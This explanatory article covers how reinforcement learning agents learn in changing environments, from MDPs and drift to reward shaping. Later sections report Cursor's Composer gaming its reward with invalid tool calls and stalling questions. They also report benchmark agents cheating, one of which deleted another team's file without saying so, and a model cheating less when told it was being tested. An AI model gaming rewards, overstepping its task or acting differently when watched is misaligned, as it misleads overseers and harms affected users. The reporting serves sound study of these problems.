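# How reinforcement learning agents learn from reward in an unknown and changing environment

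## What reinforcement learning is and what makes an environment change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do from numerical rewards. The agent acts, receives a reward based on the result, and over time shifts towards actions that earn higher rewards. It isn't told the correct actions and doesn't need a description of its environment in advance. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play backgammon and Go, time traffic lights, and fit chatbots such as ChatGPT to human preferences.

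### The loop and its vocabulary

At each time step t, the agent observes the state of its environment, Sₜ, and picks an action, Aₜ. One step later, it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, the environment enters a new state, Sₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats. The environment is everything outside the agent. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, defines this as whatever the agent cannot change at will, which includes even a robot's own motors and the calculation of its reward.

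Suppose a courier makes the same delivery every morning and can choose between two routes. Route A takes 20 minutes on average and route B takes 30, but the courier doesn't know this at the start. The reward is minus the number of minutes taken, so a 20-minute trip earns −20 and a quicker trip earns more.

The return, Gₜ, is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones discounted: Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.9 suits a courier who expects about ten more trips. With this γ, the expected return is −20 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −200 for taking route A every morning and −300 for taking route B.

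A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The value of a state, vπ(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows π. The value of an action, qπ(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. For a courier whose policy is always to take A, going by B once has a value of −30 + 0.9 × (−200) = −210, which is 10 worse than the −200 for sticking to A. The agent receives rewards from the environment, but it has to estimate values from experience because they are predictions of future rewards.

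A model describes how the environment responds to actions, though many agents don't use one. It usually takes the form p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The courier's MDP has a single state. Sutton and Barto's example of a can-collecting robot has two, battery high and battery low. Searching finds more cans than waiting does, and each can gives a reward of 1, but searching on a low battery risks a breakdown and a rescue, which gives a reward of −3. Values let the robot weigh the cans it could collect now against possible penalties later.

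The Markov property is the condition that only the present state matters for predicting the future. Sutton and Barto treat it as a requirement on the state rather than a claim about the world. The state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. This requirement matters a good deal once the environment starts to change.

### Feedback that grades and feedback that corrects

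The reward evaluates only the action the agent took, not the alternatives. A courier who takes route B and receives −30 cannot tell whether that is good without knowing the reward for route A. Sutton and Barto call this evaluative feedback. Instructive feedback gives the correct action regardless of what the learner did, like a dispatcher who says "take A" after every trip. Supervised learning, which trains a program on examples that people have labelled with the right answer, uses instructive feedback.

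Evaluation is much easier to supply than instruction. Timing the courier's trip takes only a stopwatch, while a dispatcher would have to know the roads already to say which route is best. But an agent that learns from evaluation must try actions in order to compare them, and in a changing world it must keep trying them again. If route A gets faster while the courier is taking route B, the courier's rewards won't show it.

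The idea of learning from reward is older than computers. In 1911, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike stated it as the law of effect, under which an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Alan Turing applied the idea to machines in a 1948 report. In his design for a "pleasure-pain system", the machine made a random choice wherever its instructions had a gap and recorded that choice provisionally. A pain signal cancelled all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal made them permanent.

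Twenty years later Donald Michie and his colleague Chambers used a controller called BOXES to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart ran out of track. Widrow and Smith had worked on the same task in 1964, using feedback from a teacher who could already balance the pole, so the two projects cover both kinds of feedback.

The MDP came from a separate field, optimal control, in which engineers compute the best policy from a complete model, without learning. Richard Bellman introduced it in 1957. According to Sutton and Barto, the two lines of research joined fully only in 1989, when Chris Watkins developed Q-learning, which estimates the values of an MDP's best policy by trial and error.

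### A changing environment as a sequence of MDPs

In an ordinary MDP, the probabilities never change. A changing, or non-stationary, environment is a sequence of MDPs, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, whose transition probabilities or rewards are not all the same. As the can-collecting robot's battery ages, a search becomes more likely to leave the charge low, which changes the transition probabilities. If the office switches to reusable bottles, the robot finds fewer cans per search, which changes the rewards.

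*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) describes a changing environment as a sequence of Markov decision processes (MDPs), with changepoints T₁, T₂, … marking when one MDP replaces another. The sets of possible states and actions stay the same. With no changepoints, the environment is an ordinary MDP. At the other extreme, every step is a changepoint. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) allows more to vary, including what the agent can observe and which actions it can take.

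The best policy may therefore have to be a sequence. Chen and Allen (2025) stress in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* that the right action for the same state can change over time in such an environment.

Whether an environment counts as changing also depends on what the agent can observe. For example, a courier's route A passes a market square and takes 50 minutes on market days and 20 on other days. If the courier knows whether it is a market day, this is a fixed MDP with two states; otherwise, route A appears to keep changing. In principle, adding the date to the state makes any changing environment stationary. But the environment remains just as hard to learn, because no state ever recurs and what the courier learns one morning applies to no other.

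### Four ways the roads can change

Run and Ding sort changes by what changes, how the change unfolds, and how much of it the agent can observe. Four cases are very common, and a real environment may well combine several of them.

Gradual drift is the mildest. A new housing estate fills up beside route A, and the trip gets a few seconds slower every week. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models drift as a hidden quantity that moves a little at each step, along a noisy sine wave for instance, and alters the transition probabilities as it goes. Last week's experience is slightly wrong but still worth having. (The vocabulary is a nuisance here. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, call this slow movement through intermediate stages "incremental", and keep "gradual" for a transition in which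 old and new conditions overlap, as when a road is shut on some mornings before it shuts for good.)

An abrupt change would be a bridge on route A closing overnight. Everything the courier knows about A is now out of date, and the more mornings the courier spent learning it, the more evidence there is for the wrong answer. The courier has to notice the change and then give less weight to earlier observations.

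The market square is a case of hidden context, an unobserved condition that determines how the environment currently behaves. Traffic signal control is another. In Padakandla's example, the agent sets the length of the green light and observes how full each lane is, but the rate at which cars arrive varies with the time of day and with events in the city. Old conditions come back, so an agent that discards what it learnt on one market day has to relearn it on the next. But if a bridge closes for good, the agent loses nothing by forgetting the old conditions.

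In the last case, several rival couriers serve the same district and are learning too. Each finds that A is quicker, so they crowd onto it, A slows down, and some of them try B. The roads haven't changed, and the whole system of roads and couriers may follow fixed rules throughout, as the theory of Markov games describes it. But each courier sees travel times shift as the others learn, a point Padakandla makes about multi-agent learning in general. Unlike a bridge closure, these shifts depend partly on the courier's own choices, because switching to B changes what the rivals experience and so what they do next.

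### Shifts that the agent causes by learning

An agent's data can change even when the world does not. Suppose that at first the courier tosses a coin each morning to choose a route, and trips average 25 minutes. Some weeks later, the courier takes route A nine mornings in ten, and the average has fallen to 21 minutes, though the roads have not changed.

Values also change. With γ at 0.9, taking B today and going back to the coin tomorrow has a value of −30 + 0.9 × (−250) = −255. Taking B today and A every day after that has a value of −210, as before. So the value of route B can rise by 45 just because the courier makes better choices later. Sutton and Barto make this point when they observe that a learner faces changing decision problems even when the underlying task is fixed and involves no chance.

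Cossu and colleagues draw a similar distinction for programs that classify streams of data. In virtual drift, new kinds of input appear, but the right answer for every earlier input stays the same. In real drift, the right answer for the same input changes. Applied to reinforcement learning, this means the environment has changed if the same action in the same state now leads to different outcome probabilities. If those probabilities are the same, the agent's own policy caused the shift in the data it sees.

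An agent's actions can also change the environment. If a courier's heavy van breaks up the surface of route A, the route becomes slower for everybody. This is a real change in the environment, unlike an improvement in the courier's average. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) classifies changes by their cause: passive changes happen regardless of what the agent does, active changes result from the agent's behaviour, and hybrid changes involve both.

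### What the proofs assume

Sutton and Barto write that problems that are "effectively nonstationary are the most common in reinforcement learning", but the classical convergence proofs assume a fixed Markov decision process (MDP). Most of the difficulties in this subject come from that mismatch.

The best-known guarantee concerns Q-learning. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026) gives a version in which the agent's estimates converge with probability one to the optimal action values if the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The theorem assumes a single finite MDP, and the optimal values solve an equation that contains that MDP's probabilities. If the probabilities change, the solution changes too, and the estimates are then approaching values that are no longer optimal.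 Padakandla explicitly lists the assumption that transitions and rewards do not vary over time. A courier whose bridge may close next week also cannot try every action infinitely often before it closes.

The word "effectively" in Sutton and Barto's remark includes the shifts that the agent causes by learning, and the theorem handles those reasonably well. The agent can change its policy freely as long as it keeps visiting every state and action. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) shows that this condition is necessary, using a very simple problem. Every state pays a reward of 1 and future rewards are ignored, so the correct value is 1 everywhere. If the process can leave some state and never return, the estimate for that state can stay wrong forever. An agent's own learning therefore threatens the guarantee only if it stops some of these visits,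 but when the world itself changes, continued visits are not enough to preserve the guarantee.

In Chen and Allen's experiments, ordinary Q-learning failed to find the best policy in a small grid world whose dynamics varied with time, but versions that kept separate values for separate times found it. This kind of change is fairly easy to handle, though. Keeping separate values for separate times helps only if the same schedule repeats, and bridge closures don't follow a schedule.

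Theorists have since extended some of the proofs to environments that change. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats an environment that switches at random among several MDPs, and proves that temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating the value of a policy, still converges. The estimates converge to the values of a blend of the MDPs, each weighted by its long-run share of the time. If market days occur at random and make up half of the courier's days, route A averages 35 minutes and route B averages 30. A courier who relies on the converged values therefore takes B every morning and averages 30 minutes. A courier who could tell the days apart would take A on ordinary days and B on market days, and average 25.

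## Deciding whether a problem calls for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a reasonable choice when somebody can score the results, nobody can list the correct actions, no reliable model exists, mistakes are tolerable, and the world changes more slowly than the agent can relearn. Weak guarantees don't rule it out, since every alternative has its own requirements.

The first two conditions often go together, as they do for the courier with a stopwatch. Speech is a more striking case. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, Khurram Javed remarks that if he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Richard Sutton does to say "Paris", a very different sound would come out. No teacher can supply the right muscle movements for somebody else's body, but anyone can hear whether the word came out right. (Sutton,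 co-author of the standard textbook, and Javed, his former student, have founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience.)

Whether a reliable model exists depends partly on how much engineering effort it takes to build one. When the interviewer brought up self-driving cars trained mainly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator. A team that can build an accurate simulator, and keep it accurate, can let the agent make its mistakes there. Otherwise the agent makes them in the real world, where the consequences have to be tolerable. Padakandla sees it as a drawback that reinforcement learning has suited only low-risk domains, such as video games and pricing, and hopes that methods for changing environments will remove this limitation. That seems optimistic, because an agent that learns by trial and error will still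 make mistakes while it adapts.

### How long the world must hold still

The last condition comes down to a calculation. Let N be the number of trials between one change and the next, and L the number the agent needs to relearn after a change. While relearning, it loses an average of c per trial compared with the policy that is best at that moment. (The total of such losses is called dynamic regret.) Spread over the whole period, the loss is cL/N per trial. If the best fixed policy loses d per trial, learning pays only when cL/N is less than d, or

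N > (c/d) × L.

Suppose the bridge on the courier's route A alternates between open and closed, staying in each state for the same number of trips. Route A takes 20 minutes when the bridge is open and 50 when it is closed, and route B always takes 30. A courier who always knew the state of the bridge would average 25 minutes, and one who always took B would average 30, so d is 5.

A courier who learns, but needs ten trips to change habits, loses 20 minutes on each of those trips after a closure and 10 minutes on each after a reopening. That makes c equal to 15, so N has to exceed 30. If the bridge changes every 100 trips, the learner averages 26.5 minutes a trip, which is clearly better than taking B every morning. If it changes every 20, the learner averages 32.5 minutes and would do better to always take B. Learning therefore helps here only if the time between changes is more than three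 times as long as the agent takes to relearn.

The calculation slightly overstates how well the learner does. A courier on route B finds out that the bridge has reopened only by trying A now and then, and the calculation leaves out the losses on those trips. L may also be far larger than ten. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* that existing deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which use large neural networks, typically start from scratch on a new task, in which case L is as long as the original training. On the other hand, ten couriers who pool their results can make ten trips in a single morning. A builder can roughly estimate N from old records and L by staging a change in a test.

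### What the other methods need to know

Supervised learning needs labelled examples, and the labels must still be correct. If an experienced dispatcher can provide them, supervised learning is the better choice, because nobody has to drive the slow route to find out that it is slow. But someone has to label new examples every time the environment changes.

Planning computes a policy from a model and a goal, as Richens (2025) notes in *General agents need world models*. It works well where the rules are known. Sutton's examples are board games and formal mathematics, where software can determine exactly what each move or proof step leads to. A planner can also react to change faster than any learner. If somebody corrects the map when the bridge closes, the courier's next trip goes by B, and L is zero. But the planner keeps sending the courier to the closed bridge until somebody makes that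 correction.

Adaptive control falls between planning and learning, and it suits problems where the engineer knows the form of the equations but not all the numbers in them. A lorry's cruise control, for instance, can use Newton's laws without knowing the weight of the load. It compares the acceleration it predicted with the one it measured, revises its estimate of the weight, and recalculates the throttle. With a single unknown number this takes few measurements, and engineers can often prove that the system will stay stable. Adaptive control is the better choice for machinery whose physics is well understood and whose parameters drift. It works badly when the equations themselves are wrong. If they don't account for ice on the road, for example, the cruise control will wrongly change its estimate of the weight when the wheels slip.

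To build a fixed policy that tolerates variation, engineers need to know only the range of conditions it may meet. "Always take B" is such a policy, since the worst trip on B takes 30 minutes and the worst on A takes 50. Fixed policies like this suit environments that change too fast for an agent to relearn, or where a mistake could kill somebody. Engineers can test them thoroughly before release because they won't change afterwards. Engineers may still use reinforcement learning to find such a policy, by training in a simulator that varies friction and loads at random. A policy with memory may even be able to identify its current conditions without further training.

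### Packet routing

Routing in computer networks was an early test of reinforcement learning in a changing environment. A message travels through a network in packets, and each node must pass each one to a neighbour without seeing the whole network. *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks* (Boyan and Littman, 1994) introduced Q-routing, a method that puts a small learner in every node.

Each node keeps a table with an estimated delivery time for every combination of destination and neighbour. When it sends a packet to a neighbour, the neighbour immediately replies with its own best estimate of the time remaining. The node adds the time the packet spent in its queue and in transmission, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the total, usually halfway. For example, if the old estimate was 20 units of time, and the packet waited 4, took 1 to transmit and has 19 to go by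 the neighbour's estimate, the total is 24 and the new estimate is 22. The node learns from every packet it sends without waiting for it to reach its destination.

Boyan and Littman simulated several networks and give detailed results for an irregular grid of 36 nodes. They compared Q-routing with a fixed router that always used the path with the fewest steps. The fixed router is optimal when traffic is light, and Q-routing came close to it after an inefficient start. As traffic grew, the fixed router kept sending packets through two nodes in the middle of the grid until they clogged. Q-routing sent some of the traffic on a longer route across the top and kept delivering efficiently until the load was considerably higher.

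They then changed the network while it ran. Q-routing reacted quickly when they cut links. When traffic switched back and forth between running up and down the grid and running across it, delivery suffered only briefly after each switch. Q-routing also adapted quickly when traffic rose, but it adapted much more slowly when traffic fell again, and never got back to the shortest paths. A node updates its estimate only for the neighbour it uses, so a route that was once congested keeps its bad estimate after the congestion clears. The courier who settles on B while the bridge is closed has the same problem.

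The usual remedy, trying other routes at random, lengthens queues for all traffic here. Boyan and Littman instead had each node collect estimates from all its neighbours before every decision. This matched the shortest paths in light traffic but did worse than plain Q-routing in heavy traffic, because the nodes kept switching between the route through the centre and the one across the top. They knew of no single algorithm that was best at every load.

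The experiment is good evidence that adapting works better than not adapting. It is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning in particular, because the learning router was compared with one that ignored queues, and Boyan and Littman concede that their simulations were not fully realistic.

### A coding model retrained every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, uses feedback from users to retrain one of its models, Composer, which writes and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company's own account from early 2026 by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that engineers can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well, but that the programmer is much harder to simulate. So Cursor lets real programmers supply the reward.

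In each cycle, the engineers first collect billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The engineers then test the new version to check that it has not got worse, and release it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which matters because users are then responding to the version being trained, or one almost identical to it.

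In a comparison between versions, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the company that sells the product reported them without sample sizes or margins of error. They also provide little evidence about change, because nobody kept one version fixed to measure how quickly it became outdated.

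The account describes two ways Composer learnt to avoid a bad reward without completing its task. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and the engineers at first threw away any training example with an invalid call. Composer learnt to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the bad reward, so the engineers began counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer learnt to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. The engineers noticed the rate of edits falling and changed the reward again.

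Javed accepts Cursor's models as examples of continual learning but calls the method very inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else in the batch. In the earlier calculation, pooling feedback shortens L only for changes that many users share. If one firm adopts new coding conventions, its feedback may be a tiny share of the billions of tokens in the pool. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations. They also expect feedback to become less frequent as Composer takes on longer tasks, but each piece to be more informative.

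### The case for learning from experience

Composer began as a model trained largely on what people had written. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that this kind of training is reaching its limit, because high-quality human data is running out and a system that imitates people can't discover what people don't know. They argue that an agent's own experience gets richer as the agent gets better. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks proofs.

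Silver and Sutton want agents to learn continuously over months or years, with rewards that measure consequences. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess whether it is good, whereas someone who eats the cake can report on it. Such an agent could also adjust to broken hardware or a pandemic, while a fixed system would carry on as before. This claim about adapting is the most relevant to changing environments, but it has the least evidence. AlphaProof learnt with a perfect scorer and rules that never change, and Silver and Sutton say that the earlier game-playing agents did not move from simulation to reality.

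In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) disputes how far experience can replace human data. She is responding to an earlier essay by Sutton, but her point applies here too. A system learning a game can get new information by playing more rounds. Nobody can generate new facts that way for a language system, which largely has to model human knowledge.

The more serious objection concerns the reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward for a fitness assistant, and that users' feedback could correct it over time, though they acknowledge that this guarantees nothing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*,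 he "strenuously" disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make them obey people or care about human welfare. In the comments, he concedes that an agent that never stops learning soon becomes familiar with each new situation, but he makes an exception for irreversible actions.

That exception is hard to avoid. People can correct a reward by trial and error only if everyone survives the errors, which is the condition about tolerable mistakes on a much larger scale. Cursor's engineers could repair Composer's reward because they noticed the problem and it caused only a few annoying sessions.

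### A world too big to stand still

Sutton and Javed also argue that continual learning would be necessary even if the world never changed. Their "big world hypothesis" is that no agent can come close to matching the complexity of the world, if only because the world contains so many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and it does best by tuning them to the part of the world it is currently in. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) describes the world as appearing "complex and non-stationary" to an agent of limited capacity.

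Suppose the courier works half the time in a northern district, where main roads take 20 minutes, and half in a southern one, where they take 50. Side roads take 30 everywhere. The courier can remember only one figure for main roads and one for side roads. The average for main roads is 35, so a courier who stores that takes side roads every day and averages 30 minutes. Even though the roads never change, a courier who keeps learning and updates the figure after each move can get close to 25, given long enough stays in each district.

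A slightly larger memory would solve this courier's problem for good, so building a bigger agent may seem to be enough. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, accept the big world hypothesis but object to the usual way of formalising it, by limiting the agent's capacity. Such limits can be arbitrary, and they get in the way of making agents larger, which has driven much of the progress in machine learning. They instead treat the agent as a program running inside its environment, like a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. Because the agent is part of its environment, it is always smaller than the environment, however much it grows.

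They also show that an agent in this setting does worse if it stops learning. But this result is partly built into the goal they give the agent, which they call interactivity and which measures how well the agent keeps adapting. It doesn't follow that a courier rewarded for speed would do worse if it stopped learning.

A system can adapt without retraining, and this is the objection that matters most to a builder. For example, a courier who writes down "bridge closed" has adapted in one trip without changing any driving habits. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that stored notes and text in the model's context can replace weight changes for most practical purposes. It makes this claim fairly confidently but offers no experiment.

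Javed answers that notes help only if the model has already learnt what to do with them. He gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, because everything they knew about walking depended on that sense, and being told what has happened doesn't help. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

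## Choosing the reward and foreseeing what it will teach

After choosing reinforcement learning, a builder must express the task as a number. For the courier, the reward could simply be minus the number of minutes taken. But the firm may also care about fuel, noise and whether parcels arrive intact, and the agent learns nothing about these unless they change its reward.

### Which goals a sum of rewards can express

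Sutton's reward hypothesis is that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out what a goal must be like for this to be true. It treats a goal as a preference between histories, and between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preference has to meet five conditions.

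Completeness requires a firm to either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. A firm that considers faster deliveries and quieter streets incomparable violates completeness. Transitivity rules out cycles, because a firm that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

Independence means that mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them. A budget can violate this condition. Suppose the firm wants the shortest average trip that keeps tolls to an average of £2 a day, and a tunnel takes 10 minutes but costs £4. If the courier must use the same road every day, the firm prefers route B (30 minutes, free) to the tunnel because the tunnel exceeds the budget. If the courier instead takes route A (20 minutes, free) on half the days, using B on the other half gives an average of 25 minutes, while using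 the tunnel gives an average of 15 minutes and exactly £2, so the firm now prefers the tunnel.

Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. No such gamble exists for a firm that would refuse even the slightest extra risk of a fatal crash, no matter how many minutes it would save.

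These four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that every history has a utility, u, whose expected value ranks the gambles. A builder could then reward the agent at each step with the change in utility, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, to remove this dependence on the past. Put the same step t in front of two possible futures. The strength of the preference between them may shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, but that factor must depend on t alone. The utility of a step followed by a history h then splits into two parts:

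u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

This is the usual return, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists if and only if the goal meets all five conditions.

The fifth condition fails when the past changes what is desirable next. Suppose chance decides whether Monday's trip takes 20 minutes or 30, and the courier can choose either length on Tuesday. A firm that wants above all a predictable total prefers 30 minutes after 20 and 20 after 30, so that the total is always 50. A reward based on Tuesday's trip alone can't teach the courier this. The state must also include Monday's time, as the Markov property requires.

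A common objection is that people's choices are often irrational and so break the conditions. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That is fair, but it does little to help engineers who infer the reward from what people do, as Cursor's engineers did. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable reward exists, so somebody still has to know the preferences well enough to write it down.

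### Whether one number is enough

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, arguing in *Reward is Enough* that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. One of their examples is an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. The reward is simple, but because the environment is complex, the agent may need to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and even build a company to collect as many as possible.

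Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that most real decisions involve several conflicting aims. Silver and his co-authors had suggested combining them with weights, but some reasonable compromises are never chosen, whatever the weights. Suppose route A takes 20 minutes and disturbs ten households, route B takes 30 and disturbs none, and route C takes 26 and disturbs five. If the firm counts each disturbed household as w extra minutes, C beats A only when w is above 1.2, and beats B only when w is below 0.8. No value of w meets both conditions, so the firm would never choose C, though it might well want the fastest route that disturbs at most six households, which is C.

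This objection is weaker than it looks, because the firm can still use a single number if it gives up fixed weights and subtracts, say, 1,000 for any trip that disturbs more than six households. If the limit applies to a monthly total, the builder has to add the running total to the state. A single number can't, however, express strict priority, where no gain in one aim makes up for any loss in another. A firm that refuses all extra risk has such a priority, but few firms that run vans are that strict.

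Vamplew and colleagues have a better argument for recording the parts of the reward separately in a changing world. A courier who records minutes and disturbed households separately can switch routes on the day the firm decides that noise matters more, while one who has recorded only the combined reward has to drive the routes again to find out which is now best. Separate records also make bad decisions easier to explain.

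They also compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Listing several aims, such as safety alongside pebbles, reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because any aim the builder leaves out still adds nothing to the reward.

### Paying for success or for progress

A sparse reward is given only for success, which leaves little room for misunderstanding but can make learning very slow. If a delivery takes ten correct turns in a row, each a choice between two streets, a courier who turns at random succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts and learns almost nothing from the failures. A dense reward is also given for progress, so the agent can learn from each turn, but the builder has to decide what counts as progress.

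In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show the same mistake in an example with only a handful of states, which could equally be about a courier.

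Suppose the courier starts four blocks from the customer. The reward is −1 for each block travelled and 100 for the delivery, with no discounting, so going straight there earns 96. The firm then adds a bonus of 3 for every block towards the customer, which raises the return from the direct trip to 108. A block forward now earns 2 and a block back loses 1, so going back one block and forward again adds 1 to the return. The courier can therefore always earn more by delaying the delivery.

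The solution is to take the bonus back when the agent loses ground. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper on which Klassen was lecturing, give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the courier's potential is −3 for each block still to go and γ = 1, the bonus adds 3 for a block forward and subtracts 3 for a block back. A loop therefore still lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before the bonus.

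To see that this never changes which policy is best, add up the extra rewards over a whole history, discounting them as usual:

[γΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀)] + γ[γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + γ²[γΦ(S₃) − Φ(S₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(S₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(S₁), so they cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(S₂) and each later term in this telescoping sum, so only γⁿΦ(Sₙ) − Φ(S₀) remains after n steps. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(Sₙ) approaches zero as n grows. If the task can end, the builder sets the potential of every end state to zero.

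The remaining term, −Φ(S₀), depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and the policies' ranking stays the same. The courier starts with a potential of −12, so the return of every completed delivery rises by exactly 12, however many loops it includes.

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change can lead to a worse policy unless the builder knows something more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described all the changes that are harmless in a given task. (*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the original guarantee to several agents, whose equilibria stay the same.)

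The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. For the courier who chooses between A and B every morning, that value is −200, so F is 0.9 × (−200) + 200 = 20 on every trip. The reward for A becomes 0 and the reward for B becomes −10. A single trip by B now shows how much worse it is than the best choice, without any need to estimate future rewards. A builder who knew these values wouldn't need a learning agent, so in practice the potential is a guess. In one experiment, Ng, Harada and Russell used the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 because the agent's moves succeeded only 80% of the time. They report that potentials of this kind can greatly reduce learning time.

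The guess can also safely go out of date. If a bridge closes and the potential still rewards the courier for approaching it, learning takes longer, but the potential doesn't change which policy is best for the new roads. Ordinary progress bonuses and most exploration bonuses lack this guarantee.

### Why agents take the reward literally

Suppose a delivery agent loses one point of reward for each minute until the parcel lands on the customer's property. A human driver would carry the parcel to the door because they know what deliveries are for. An agent that starts without background knowledge has only the reward to guide it. Throwing the parcel over the fence saves a minute, so the agent becomes more likely to throw it as it learns. If that broke a vase inside, the agent's data wouldn't record the damage.

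Language models know a great deal about what people want, but they still engage in reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models earned high observed rewards in simple test worlds while doing poorly on safety objectives that the reward left out. They did this even without training on those tasks. Reinforcement learning did not correct it, as expected, because an agent can't learn from an objective that never affects its reward.

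In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

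Cheating rates for the 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the best models could be due to chance. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be explained that way.

A low rate of cheating in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and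 peralice calls the result very tentative.

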